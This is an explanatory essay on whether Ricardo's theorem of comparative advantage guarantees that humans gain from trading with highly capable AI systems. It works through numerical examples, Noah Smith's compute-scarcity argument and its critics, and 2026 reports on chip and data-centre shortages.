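# Gains from trade between humans and AI systems: whether they exist and how large they are

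## What the theorem of comparative advantage proves

Comparative advantage is the standard explanation in economics of why people, firms and countries trade. The idea goes back to 1817, when the English economist David Ricardo argued that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything with less labour than the other. On his account, the gains depend on how much of one product each country gives up to make another.

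Economists and commentators now apply the idea to artificial intelligence. They reason that if a country that is worse at everything can trade profitably with a country that is better at everything, then people can do the same with AI systems that outdo them at everything, and human work will continue to pay. The argument is older than today's AI. The economist James Miller, in an article that the economics website Econlib (2003) discussed, imagined robots producing large amounts of wine and cake, and concluded that people would always find it profitable to make at least one of the two. In the best-known recent version, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepted that AI may one day beat people at every conceivable task, but still thought it possible, perhaps likely, that most people would have well-paid jobs. The Harvard economist David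 Deming makes the same case for machines that are better than people at "literally everything", and extends it to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at practically every task.

The theorem these writers appeal to is correct and surprising, but it proves less than they need.

### The terms and Ricardo's example

A party has an absolute advantage in a product if it can produce more of it than another party with the same time or resources. Opportunity cost is the most valuable alternative a party gives up by using its time or resources in a particular way. A party has a comparative advantage in a product if it can produce it at a lower opportunity cost than the other party, even if the other party has the absolute advantage.

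A 2026 Econlib article illustrates the difference with a weaver's workshop in Lancashire around 1800. The master weaver does every task, including winding yarn onto bobbins, better than the apprentice and twice as fast. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because if the master wound them, he would have less time at the loom, where only he can keep up the pace the merchant demands.

The original example comes from Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a quantity of cloth and 120 to make a quantity of wine. Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine, so it has the absolute advantage in both. Modern retellings usually count hours instead of men. Without trade, England spends 220 hours making one unit of each product, and Portugal spends 170. If England instead makes two units of cloth (200 hours),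 Portugal makes two units of wine (160 hours), and they swap one unit for one, both countries end up with the same goods as before, but England has saved 20 hours and Portugal 10.

The saving comes from a difference in opportunity costs. To make a unit of cloth, England gives up 100/120 of a unit of wine, or about 0.83, while Portugal gives up 90/80, or 1.125. Both countries gain from trading at any rate between those two, including one for one. That is why, as Ricardo saw, Portugal would import cloth even though it could make it with less labour than England.

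### One person and one AI system

The same reasoning applies to a person and an AI system. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the person and the company that operates the AI system each want some analyses and some inspections done. An hour of the AI system's time means an hour on a fixed amount of compute, the computing capacity that runs such systems.

| | Analyses in an hour | Or inspections in an hour | Opportunity cost of one inspection |
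|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 analysis |
| AI system | 1,000 | 500 | 2 analyses |

The AI system is a thousand times as productive as the person at analyses and 250 times as productive at inspections, so it has an absolute advantage in both. But the AI system gives up two analyses for each inspection it carries out, while the person gives up only half an analysis. She therefore has the comparative advantage in inspections, and the AI system has it in analyses.

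Suppose the two sides agree to trade one analysis for each inspection. The person spends an hour on two inspections and trades them for two analyses, when she could have made only one herself in that hour. The company gives up two analyses for the two inspections, when doing them itself would have meant giving up four. Economists call this rate the terms of trade, and here any rate between 0.5 and 2 analyses per inspection can leave both sides better off. Below 0.5 she would do better to make her own analyses, and above 2 the company would do better to have its AI system do the inspections.

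An AI system's comparative advantage doesn't change when it improves by the same factor at every task. Adam, one of two gardeners in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (Hendrickson 2026), can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas, so he gives up 4 carrots for each banana. He then discovers a technology that makes him ten times as productive at everything, and can grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas. He still gives up 4 carrots for each banana, and should still stick to carrots. Similarly, an AI system that advances from 1,000 analyses or 500 inspections to 10,000 or 5,000 still gives up two analyses for each inspection, and the range of acceptable prices still runs from 0.5 to 2.

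So far the arithmetic supports Smith, Deming and Hendrickson. A machine's being better at everything does not by itself rule out profitable trade.

### The theorem, stated exactly

The theorem proves that voluntary trade makes neither party worse off than it would be without trade (autarky), and that a gain exists only if the parties' relative costs differ.

The proof for two parties and two products is short. Let *p* be the price of an inspection, measured in analyses, *h* the person's opportunity cost of an inspection and *a* the AI system's. The person gains by selling inspections if *p* is greater than *h*, and the company gains by buying them if *p* is less than *a*. So if *h* is less than *a*, both gain at any price between the two. If *h* is greater than *a*, both gain at any price between the two when the company sells inspections and the person sells analyses. If *h* equals *a*,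 no price benefits both.

If the person is as before but the AI system can make 1,000 analyses or 2,000 inspections in an hour, she and the AI system both give up half an analysis to make an inspection. Neither she nor the company can then gain from trade. At a price above 0.5 analyses per inspection, the company would rather have the AI system do the inspections. Below 0.5, she would rather make analyses. At 0.5, neither side gets anything it could not have made alone. This AI system is no worse than the first at analyses and is better at inspections, the one kind of work in which she had a comparative advantage.

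Smith's essay states that every person and every AI "always has a comparative advantage at something". Anderson's survey of trade theory, which defines comparative advantage by comparing the relative prices that would hold in each country without trade, likewise concludes that a country must have one in some good. Taken literally, that is false in the case just described. Such exact equality is very rare, but a person can have a comparative advantage and still gain almost nothing from trade. If the AI system makes 1,999 inspections instead of 2,000, it gives up 0.50025 analyses for each inspection, and the person regains her comparative advantage. At the best exchange rate she could hope for, an hour of inspecting would bring her 1.0005 analyses instead of 1, a gain of less than two seconds' worth of work.

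The general statements of the theorem allow for ties in the same way. In *The Gains from International Trade*, the American economist Paul Samuelson (1939) tried to prove only that some trade is better than no trade. He thought nobody could show rigorously that free trade is better for a country than every other kind of trade. In his notes he allows that a country may end up with "more (or equal)" consumption of every good, and he treats the equal case as a trivial exception. That case can arise when costs are constant. It probably is trivial for countries with thousands of products and different climates. But the example of the person and the AI system has constant costs, and nothing guarantees that the costs of people and machines will stay far apart.

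Deardorff (1980), in *The General Validity of the Law of Comparative Advantage*, reached the same inequality for any number of countries and goods, provided that markets are competitive and that there are no economies of scale (which are a separate source of gains from trade). His proof goes roughly as follows:

1. A country that opens to trade can still produce everything that it produced alone.
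2. Its producers choose the output that is worth most at the new prices, so the country's income is enough to buy at least its old basket of goods.
3. Its consumers therefore keep the old basket or choose another that they like at least as well.

No step in the proof guarantees a strict improvement. Relative costs must differ for either side to gain, but that difference doesn't guarantee that both will. Deardorff also describes a case in which relative costs differ and one side gains nothing. When a small country trades with a large one, the price can settle at the large country's own opportunity cost. The large country then produces a different mix of goods but consumes just what it did before. An AI operator could easily be in the large country's position. If its systems must still do some inspections after it has bought all that people can supply, the price of an inspection may settle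 at the operator's own opportunity cost of two analyses, and the operator would then be just as well off without human inspectors.

The theorem also does not identify which tasks will stay with people. Deardorff shows that with many goods, the law fails for particular products and holds only as an average: countries tend to import what would be expensive for them without trade and export what would be cheap. The person does the inspections in the two-product example, but in an economy with thousands of tasks, a low relative cost in one task is only weak evidence of who will do it.

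### Size appears nowhere in the theorem

The theorem establishes whether some price can benefit both sides and, in the simple case, who sells what. The size of the gain and how the two sides divide it depend on further facts. Deardorff remarks that the classical theory predicts the direction of trade but not its magnitude. Bernhofen and Brown report that economists have mostly used computer models of whole economies to estimate the magnitude. The gain need not be dramatic. When Japan opened to trade in the nineteenth century after some two hundred years of near-isolation, economists estimate that it gained no more than 9 per cent of its GDP.

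Some writers who apply the theorem to AI acknowledge its limits. The Econlib article with the weaver says that both parties are better off, but grants that comparative advantage "says nothing about how the benefits are distributed". *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) goes further and argues that the theorem would still hold if people kept a comparative advantage in only a handful of leftover tasks, which could pay a fraction of today's wages.

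The guarantee covers a party that decides for itself, such as the inspector in the example. If a party is made up of millions of individuals, some of them can lose while the group gains. INET, the Institute for New Economic Thinking, gives the example of English landlords in the early nineteenth century, who opposed cheap imported food because they correctly expected it to cut their incomes. Deardorff, who is sympathetic to the theory, also stresses that it identifies losers as well as winners. A proof that humanity gains from trade with AI would not establish whether any given worker gains or loses.

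### What the theorem assumes

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman replied to Smith that the model, like most models, relies on simplifying assumptions that break down when it is applied far from its original setting. Four of these assumptions matter here.

Both sides must be free to decline. A party that can refuse will turn down any price that leaves it worse off than self-sufficiency, and this is the only reason trade does no harm in the theorem. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* gives the example of a dictator of England who has conquered Portugal. He would still divide the work efficiently, but he would decide whether the Portuguese gained from it. *Following in John Methuen's Early Eighteenth-Century Footsteps* (Watson, 2015) argues that the real history was close to this, and that gunboat diplomacy and gold mined by slaves lay behind the trade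 Ricardo presented as free.

Each side must also continue to exist and keep what it owns. Gains from trade can be measured against self-sufficiency only if the person will still have her land, food and energy when she turns an offer down. Ricardo recognised that this condition mattered, because he based his example on the difficulty of moving capital abroad. He wrote that if English capital and labour could move to Portugal, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would benefit from having both the wine and the cloth made there. Resources would then go to whoever uses them best, and absolute advantage would determine where goods are made.

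In the example, trading takes no time or effort, since nobody has to brief the inspector, wait for her or check her work. Deardorff's version allows for transport costs and tariffs. The inequality still holds, because parties that would lose by trading do not trade, and his definition of trade includes the case in which none takes place. Such costs therefore cannot refute the theorem, but they can cancel the whole gain. A related difficulty arises when work is a chain of steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, proves that the cheapest arrangement can give a step to AI however large the human's advantage on that step, depending on the steps just before and after it.

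The remaining assumption is that time is scarce on both sides, so an AI system that spends an hour on inspections gives up a thousand analyses. Peter Gallagher, a reader of the Econlib discussion in 2003, pointed out that Miller's robots seemed able to make more of either good without making less of the other. If an AI system could add 500 inspections without losing a single analysis, no company would give a person half an analysis for work it could get without giving up any. Smith's argument depends on this assumption too. When he republished his essay in 2026, he complained that readers had taken him to promise good jobs for everyone. He restated his claim, saying that people may keep such jobs if something limits the total amount of AI but does not also limit people. The first such limit he suggested was compute.

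## What an AI system gives up by doing a human's task

The theorem assumes that AI time is scarce, so applying it here depends on whether that is true and for how long. An argument about the future of work has to hold for decades.

### Smith's argument from scarce compute

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (17 March 2024), Noah Smith bases his argument on the scarcity of compute. Every task an AI system performs uses compute, and the world has a limited amount at any moment. Human brains and muscles use none. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, a limit that applies to only one of the producers. As AI becomes useful for more tasks, those tasks compete for the same compute, so using AI for any one of them has an opportunity cost.

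Smith's main example is a doctor's appointment. In an hour, an AI system using one gigaflop of compute (Smith uses the term loosely, for a fixed amount of computing power) produces $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour's appointment, and anything else she could do in that hour is worth much less.

If the AI system sees the patient, the hour yields $1,000 plus the value of whatever the doctor does instead, which comes to less than $1,200. The hour yields $2,200 if the doctor sees the patient and the AI system does the engineering. Leaving the patient to the doctor is therefore worth more than $1,000 extra, even though the AI system is five times as good as the doctor at seeing patients.

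In the 2026 version of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith stresses that his claim is conditional. If there are limits that hold back AI but not people, he writes, comparative advantage will ensure that people have good jobs. He gives two examples of such limits, a shortage of compute and a restriction on the energy and land that data centres may use. He thinks both amount to a limit on data centres, and he now reads his essay as a case for imposing one by law, though perhaps not a hard cap. Even with the condition, his claim is stronger than the theorem, which guarantees only that trade will not leave people worse off.

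### One investor, many copies

Before his doctor example, Smith gives an older one, which he traces to economics textbooks by Greg Mankiw and Paul Samuelson. A venture capitalist called Marc types faster than any secretary, but he hires one anyway because he can't make deals while he is typing.

The example works because Marc cannot be duplicated. If he could hire a copy of himself for less than the secretary costs per letter, the copy would do the typing and Marc would go on making deals. An AI system is software, so an operator can copy it at almost no cost. Compute remains scarce because each copy needs hardware to run on, but an operator can buy more compute, while the hours in Marc's day are fixed.

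In the doctor example, suppose the operator can get a second gigaflop. One copy of the AI system does the engineering and another sees the patient. Together they produce $3,000, less the cost of the extra compute, compared with $2,200 when the human doctor sees the patient. If the extra compute costs less than $800, the operator does better with the second copy, and the human doctor has to find other work. Smith's example works only if compute is so scarce that nobody can get the second gigaflop for less than $800.

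Smith replies that the total amount of compute doesn't matter, because it will always be finite. He is right at any given moment, because the compute is already in use and using more for one task means taking it from another. Over several years, though, owners can respond to high prices by building more.

### What happens when owners keep adding copies

Suppose that another gigaflop costs $50 an hour to supply, including its share of the chips, the building and the electricity. (The $50 is invented, like the other numbers.) The argument then goes as follows:

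1. An AI engineer produces $2,000 an hour and costs $50, so the owners of compute add capacity and run more copies.
2. The best engineering projects go first. Each further copy works on a slightly less valuable project, and the return on the last copy falls from $2,000 towards $1,000.
3. At $1,000, a copy earns as much by seeing patients, so some of the new copies work as doctors. There too, the most valuable appointments go first and the return falls.
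4. The owners go on adding copies until the last one earns only $50. Any more would lose money.

A hospital that wants one more AI appointment no longer has to take a copy of the AI system off engineering work worth $2,000 an hour. It can take the hour from the least valuable use or pay for new capacity, and either costs about $50. Some copies still produce $2,000 an hour, but the opportunity cost of an hour of AI time has fallen to the cost of producing it. If five of the human doctor's appointments do as much good as one of the AI system's, she can charge no more than $10 for each. That is her replacement cost, the value of the compute that would do her work.

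The most the inspector can earn also falls as compute becomes more plentiful. Suppose analyses sell for $1 each while compute is scarce. The company would pay her at most $2 per inspection, because its AI system could do one itself in the time it takes to do two analyses. She does two inspections an hour, so she can earn at most $4 an hour. Owners then add compute, which costs $50 an hour, until the 1,000 analyses the system can do in an hour sell for $50, or 5 cents each. The system could instead do 500 inspections in that hour, at 10 cents each, so she can now earn at most 20 cents an hour.

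Her comparative advantage has not changed. The AI system still gives up two analyses for each inspection, and the 20 cents she earns in an hour still buy four analyses, when she could make only one herself in that time. But if her rent has not changed, an hour's pay covers 95 per cent less of it. Cheap compute therefore does not abolish comparative advantage, as Smith argues, but it can make that advantage nearly worthless in terms of anything that AI doesn't make cheaper, as his critics argue. The Econlib article with the weaver, which defends the comparative-advantage argument, concedes that wages can fall in this way if compute becomes cheap enough.

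### Does greater wealth keep compute expensive?

A reader, Johannes Hoefler, put a version of this objection to Smith. He expected AI to become exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels had. Smith replied in an update that no amount of physical abundance could make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argued that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more on everything, including the best uses of AI. That spending makes those uses more valuable, so diverting AI from them means giving up more. On his account, the opportunity cost of AI time keeps rising without limit.

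Greater demand can keep the price of compute high only if supply fails to keep up. Suppose society becomes so rich that the best engineering projects are worth $20,000 an hour instead of $2,000. If another gigaflop still costs $50, owners will run more copies until the last gigaflop earns only $50. The extra wealth then increases the number of copies but does not change the opportunity cost.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if AGI can fully replace human labour, deploying it on a large scale has the same effect as a huge increase in the number of workers. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough compute. In the standard model that Epoch uses, wages are proportional to *L* to the power *a* − 1, where *L* is the amount of labour and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.5, for example,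 a hundred times as much labour cuts wages to a tenth. Wages avoid this fall only if capital or technology grows by a comparable amount.

The dispute is about how quickly people find new uses for AI labour and how quickly manufacturers can supply more of it. Steven Byrnes, in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), argues that each side relies on a principle with a long historical record. When a population grows, people find new productive work for the additional workers, and labour keeps its value. If the same holds for AGI, the price of its labour will stay high and people will keep a well-paid niche. But when demand for a manufactured product grows, manufacturers make more of it and usually learn to make it more cheaply. If AGI is like any other product, the price of its labour will be low, and people will have to compete with it.

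In the comments, Byrnes compares the manufactured case with socks. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, they would be expensive for some weeks or months, until new factories brought the price back to roughly its old level. AGI differs from socks because it can also found companies and invent new uses for itself, so more AGI leads to more demand for AGI, which leads to more factories. Supply and demand both keep growing, and the price at any time depends on which is growing faster. Smith is right only if people and machines keep finding valuable new uses for compute faster than anyone can build more of it, indefinitely. His critics are right only if supply eventually grows faster than those uses. Byrnes does not argue for either in the essay, although a footnote shows that he expects AGI labour to be very cheap.

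He concludes that the world economy would more than double every year if demand and supply both expanded as fast as the two principles imply. Most economists find that absurd, but anyone who accepts AGI and both principles has to accept this conclusion or explain what would slow the expansion.

### Newman's exchange with Smith

Steve Newman pressed Smith on the same point a few days after the essay appeared, and published their emails as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman imagined a planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth. He could not see why the overlord would employ people instead of putting every spare resource into chip factories and the solar panels and mining robots to support them. A farm robot could clear land for a chip factory, and the electricity that lights homes could power the construction. Newman granted that compute is always limited in the short term,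 but argued that in the long term the biggest opportunity cost of employing people is the compute that could have been built with the resources used to support them.

Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip fab doubles every four years, is weak evidence that compute will stay scarce. Smith's essay had used it to suggest that compute might. Energy prices have changed much less than the cost of a fab, so Smith inferred that something other than energy makes compute hard to produce. Newman asked why companies wouldn't keep building the previous kind of fab if the newest became too expensive, and Smith agreed that they would. A fab that costs twice as much may also produce far more computing power, which would make each unit of compute cheaper.

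On whether the world would eventually put its resources into turning energy into compute, Smith wrote that he did not know, since the answer depended on technology. The two men then agreed on four points:

- If some natural limit prevents people from efficiently turning more resources into AI, comparative advantage applies and there should be plenty of work.
- An artificial limit, such as a cap on the energy that goes to data centres, would have the same result.
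- Governments could instead share out the wealth, for example by nationalising natural resources, and then people would not need jobs.
- If none of this happens, a potentially large part of the population faces poverty.

Smith added that the last point applies only if AI replaces human skills in every area. Newman did not expect any serious natural limit to arise.

In agreeing, Smith concedes a good deal to Newman. Smith's essay had seemed to offer an economic reason for optimism, but in the emails that reason depends on a technological limit that Smith could not vouch for, or on a government imposing one. Newman had complained in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that Smith's case moved from economics to politics once people and AI compete for energy, because it rested on the belief that governments would not let people starve. A legal cap on data centres might well work, but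 human labour would then stay valuable because of the cap, which a government could repeal.

### How scarce compute is in late 2026

For now, Smith's condition holds. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told analysts on 17 November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, even though its data-centre revenue had grown by 110 per cent in a year. IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said Nvidia was working with its partners to get more silicon wafers, substrates (the bases that chips sit on) and advanced packaging (which joins chips and memory into one unit). In one quarter Nvidia raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, mainly to secure memory for several years. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* reports that the memory maker Micron has already contracted more than 75 per cent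 of its deliveries for fiscal 2027, and that its managers will not say when supply will catch up with demand.

Finished computing capacity is just as hard to get. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that customers use the capacity almost as fast as it is added (quoted in IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026*). He has also said that Amazon's cloud business has largely sold out its large blocks of capacity through 2027 and allocated part of 2028. Amazon reserves some capacity for customers who rent without a long commitment, but InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) found such customers struggling to rent even ordinary servers.

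Power and buildings also limit the supply of compute. Kress called the availability of land, energy and facilities critical. In the short term, money does not always buy more compute. Microsoft planned capital spending of $50 billion for the quarter that ended in September but spent $45.2 billion, because outside suppliers of computing capacity delivered late, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期* on the Taiwanese news site UDN.

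Prices offer a more direct test than complaints about shortages. Computer hardware normally loses value quickly, but Elon Musk told investors that H100s, Nvidia chips first sold in 2022, now rent for more than when they were new. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight* also reports that Musk's company SpaceX had looked for spare capacity on five kinds of chip and found none. SpaceX rents out compute and gains if investors believe in a shortage, so his account should be discounted somewhat. Still, the company's finance chief said that new installations were earning back their cost in less than a year. If that is accurate, and the chips last for several years, compute rents for several times what it costs to produce. Smith's argument depends on that gap, which is also the profit that leads owners to add copies.

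Demand has so far grown as Smith would predict. Kress said that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, had fallen by almost 60 per cent since May, which had increased both token use and demand for computing. Google's models handled more than four times as many tokens a minute for outside developers as a year earlier. The research firm Gartner, cited by Fortune (2026), expects that even a 90 per cent fall in the cost of running models will not make AI cheaper for companies, partly because AI agents use far more tokens per task.

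Falling token prices are nonetheless a reason to doubt that scarce chips will protect wages. A person competes with the price of having an AI system do the whole task, and better software and hardware can lower that price even while the rent on each chip rises.

### Is the shortage temporary?

Expansion is slow, and money can only partly speed it up. Chip factories take years to build and can cost tens of billions of dollars each, and Fortune notes that chipmakers hesitate to expand because they would bear the cost if demand collapsed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave them grounds for caution in November 2026 when he warned that several manufacturers may be counting on the same orders from the same few AI companies, although he accepted that supply is behind demand for now. In the same month, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) described analysts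 cutting their forecasts for AI construction while companies that rent out chips reported customers lined up for years. Both can be true because a shortage of finished data centres limits spending as well as supply. Finance also limits expansion, and Kress said that many AI laboratories and specialist cloud companies are growing faster than their balance sheets can support.

According to a Stanford course page, which credits its estimates to the research group Epoch AI, demand for compute grows by 310 per cent a year, while chip production grows by 45 per cent, network capacity by 35, memory bandwidth by 28 and energy capacity by 15. Newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity, so usable compute can grow faster than energy capacity, and the page is too pessimistic in concluding that the slowest input sets the limit. But the slow growth of energy capacity does explain why a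 company that solves its chip shortage may still lack the power to run the chips.

None of these limits looks permanent. Companies know how to make more wafers, memory, packaging, power stations and data centres, and they are paying to do so. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend more than $300 billion on capital projects in 2027, up from just over $200 billion in 2026. Amazon's bookings suggest that compute will stay scarce into 2028. Today's figures are a poor guide to later years, because people still do most of the work of designing chips and building power stations. If AI systems take over that work, supply and demand could both grow much faster than they do now.

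### A test: which input limits AI output, and can money expand it?

To assess the comparative-advantage argument, a reader can ask which input limits how much AI can do and whether its owners can buy more of it. If no input limits it, as seemed to be the case with James Miller's robots, its owners have no reason to trade.

If chips, memory or packaging limit the supply of AI time, as they largely do in 2026, more spending can expand it after a delay of some years. Human work can be valuable during that delay. Afterwards, the opportunity cost of AI time falls towards the cost of producing it, unless demand has kept ahead of supply. A rent on compute far above the cost of new capacity indicates that AI time is still scarce, and the scarcity is over when the two converge. If energy or land is the limit, more spending can also expand supply, but partly by outbidding people for energy and land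 they need themselves.

Sometimes the missing input is a skill that only people have, and they may be very well paid for it. But their wages then come from an absolute advantage, which Smith's argument was not supposed to need.

That leaves limits set by law, such as the restrictions on data centres that Smith now favours. These are the clearest case in which money cannot expand an input, provided that the law stays in place and is enforced. Owners would have reason to fight or evade it, because if SpaceX's figures are typical, they can recover the cost of a new installation within a year.

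## How to calculate the gain and who receives it

While compute is scarce, the gain from leaving a job to a person depends on how much of each of two products the person and the AI system can each make in an hour.

### The gain from an hour of human work

In an hour, the person can make 1 analysis or 2 inspections, and the AI system can make 1,000 analyses or 500 inspections. Suppose people cannot supply all the inspections that customers want, so the AI system makes both. The person has been making analyses for herself and switches to inspections for an hour.

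1. She carries out 2 inspections and gives up 1 analysis.
2. The AI system can do 2 fewer inspections, which frees 2/500 of an hour, or about 14 seconds.
3. In those 14 seconds the AI system makes 4 more analyses.

Customers get as many inspections as before, and there are 3 more analyses. That is the gross gain, the extra output that specialisation and exchange make possible before anyone subtracts the cost of arranging them. For any pair of producers in this position:

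gross gain per human hour = (inspections she makes × the AI system's opportunity cost of an inspection) − analyses she could have made

Here that is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

Three analyses are 0.3 per cent of what one AI system can make in an hour. This percentage depends on the number of people per system. If 250 people took over the 500 inspections that would otherwise fill a system's hour, the system could make 1,000 analyses instead of none. The people would give up making 250 analyses, so the gain would be 750. But if there were a thousand AI systems for each person, her 3 analyses would add only 0.0003 per cent to what the systems could make.

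The gain also depends on what the AI system is good at, as these variations show.

| What the AI system can make in an hour | Its opportunity cost of an inspection | Gain from an hour of the person's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 analyses or 500 inspections | 2 analyses | 3 analyses |
| 10,000 analyses or 5,000 inspections | 2 | 3 |
| 2,000 analyses or 500 inspections | 4 | 7 |
| 1,000 analyses or 1,900 inspections | 0.53 | 0.05 |
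| 1,000 analyses or 2,000 inspections | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 analyses or 4,000 inspections | 0.25 | 0.5, if she now makes analyses |

If the AI system becomes ten times better at everything, the gain is still 3 analyses, but that is a tenth as large a share of the system's output as before. The gain grows if the system improves only at analyses, and shrinks if it improves only at inspections, reaching zero at 2,000 inspections an hour. Above that rate, she has the comparative advantage in analyses and there is a small gain again.

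### How a partner's progress can make trade less valuable

Economists have debated the same effect between countries. Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, disputed the claim that a country's gains from free trade always outweigh its losses when a trading partner becomes more productive.

Samuelson's example has 100 American workers and 1,000 Chinese workers. An American worker can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2, and a Chinese worker can make 0.05 or 0.2. Everyone spends half their income on each good, and Samuelson measures real income by the geometric mean of the two quantities consumed (the square root of their product). Without trade, American real income is 0.5 per head. With trade, the United States makes only good 1 and China makes only good 2, each country trades half its output for half of the other's, and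 American real income doubles to 1 per head.

Suppose Chinese workers then become four times as productive at good 2, which China exports. Americans pay less for their imports, so their income doubles again. Suppose instead that Chinese workers become sixteen times as productive at good 1, the American export. Both countries now give up 4 units of good 1 to produce each unit of good 2, so neither has a reason to trade, and American income falls back to 0.5. Chinese income doubles and world income rises, but Americans lose all their gains from trade for as long as the new technology lasts.

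Samuelson called this example overdramatic. In an appendix he gave a milder one with three goods, in which China doubles its productivity in a good that both countries had been making. The two countries then trade more, but the United States still loses 20.63 per cent of its income.

None of this contradicts the theorem, because Americans are still no worse off than they would be without trade. Refusing to trade would not help them, and Samuelson did not recommend it.

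The inspector is in the same position as the Americans. When the AI system improves from 500 to 1,900 inspections an hour, the most she can get for an hour's work falls from 4 analyses to about 1.05. She could make 1 on her own, so she now gains at most about 5% from trade. A company that pays people for inspections has an obvious reason to make its AI system better at them.

### Dividing the gain

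The price of an inspection determines how she and the company share the gain of 3 analyses. If the price is *p* analyses, she earns 2*p* in an hour and gives up the 1 analysis she could have made, so she gains 2*p* − 1. The company saves 4 analyses and pays her 2*p*, so it gains 4 − 2*p*.

| Price of an inspection, in analyses | What she earns in an hour | Her gain | The company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
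| 0.5 (her own opportunity cost) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 (the AI system's opportunity cost) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

An equal split gives each side an extra 1.5 analyses, which raises her income by 150 per cent but adds only 0.15 per cent to what the company's AI system can make in an hour. The whole gain would quadruple her income but leave the company only 0.3 per cent better off. Trade can therefore make a great difference to people and almost none to the owners of AI, who would lose little if they stopped trading.

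In a competitive market, the price depends on the trade-off faced by the side that makes both products. Suppose that many companies own AI systems, and that for each system there are 100 people and a need for 500 inspections an hour. People supply 200 of these and the AI system does the other 300. If inspections sold for 1.5 analyses, every company would rather buy them than have its own system give up 2 analyses to do each one. There are not enough human inspectors to meet that demand, so the companies would bid the price up. If the price rose above 2, they would shift AI time into inspections until it came back down. The price therefore settles at 2, and people receive the whole gain.

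This is the earlier case of a small country that trades with a large one at the large country's prices. Samuelson points out that if China's population shrank relative to America's, Chinese income per head would rise and America's gain from trade would fall, although non-economists tend to guess the opposite.

The result reverses if people are plentiful. With 400 people for each AI system, 250 of them can do all 500 inspections and the other 150 make analyses, at 1 an hour. Any of the 150 would switch to inspections for slightly more than half an analysis per inspection, so the price falls to 0.5 and the companies receive the whole gain. As AI systems spread, there are fewer people for each system, which makes this outcome less likely. But the spread also makes analyses cheaper, which reduces the value of the inspectors' pay because they are paid in analyses.

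People also lose their share if they have only one buyer, which economists call a monopsonist. A single company that owned every AI system could offer 0.51 analyses for an inspection. The inspector would accept, because she would earn 1.02 analyses in an hour instead of 1 and no rival would offer her more.

Japan's rulers had a similar position for two centuries. *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) describes how Dutch traders had to unload their goods on a tiny island in Nagasaki harbour, where merchants bought them for the treasury of the shogun, Japan's military ruler. No other Japanese could trade with the Dutch. The treasury resold the goods inside Japan for a little over twice what it had paid.

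The Dutch still did well. Around 1830 their woollen cloth sold in Japan for between two and a half and almost five times the price of similar cloth in the Chinese port of Canton. Presumably this was because Japan had almost no other suppliers, and the Dutch could sell elsewhere. Someone who needs this week's wages to buy food is much less able to hold out for a better price.

### Tiger Woods and the lawn

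A classic parable makes the gains from trade look far larger than 0.3 per cent. The golfer Tiger Woods can mow his lawn in 2 hours, but in that time he could earn $100,000 by filming a television commercial. Joe, the boy next door, would need 4 hours, in which he could earn $24 at McDonald's. Woods mows faster, yet both gain if he pays Joe anything between $24 and $100,000. People who tell the parable usually call the gains "tremendous", and those who think that superintelligence will leave humans with jobs put the AI in Woods's place.

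The gain is indeed tremendous, at $100,000 − $24 = $99,976, but its size depends on the two figures in the story. If the commercial paid $30, the same theorem would apply, but the gain would be $6. If Woods had nothing else to do that afternoon, he would gain only a rest.

The story also depends on Woods mowing only twice as fast as Joe while earning thousands of times as much at his other work. Mowing the lawn therefore costs Woods about 4,000 times what it costs Joe. In the example of the AI system and the inspector, the opportunity costs differ by a factor of 4. A superintelligence's advantages may not be as uneven as Woods's. A machine that earned as much per hour as he does but could mow the lawn in one second would give up about $14 of other earnings by mowing. That is less than the $24 Joe would give up, so the machine's owner would have no reason to hire him.

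The parable also doesn't show who gets the $99,976. If several other teenagers on the street own mowers, Woods can hire one for not much more than $24 and keep nearly all of the gain. To apply the story to AI, a reader would need to know what an extra hour of AI time is worth, how quickly the AI can do the human's task, and how many people are competing for the work.

### What countries have gained from trade

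Economists have measured the gain from trade between countries, but it is difficult because they need to know what a country would be like without trade, and hardly any country has ever been without it. Japan before 1859 is the best-known exception. The figure given earlier, at most 9 per cent of GDP, comes from Bernhofen and Brown's study of Japan's opening to trade.

We can try their method on the inspector first. At the AI system's exchange rate, she sells 2 inspections and receives 4 analyses. Before trade, an inspection was worth half an analysis to her, so at that old price the 2 inspections she sells are worth 1 analysis. Her gain is therefore 3 analyses, which matches the formula's result.

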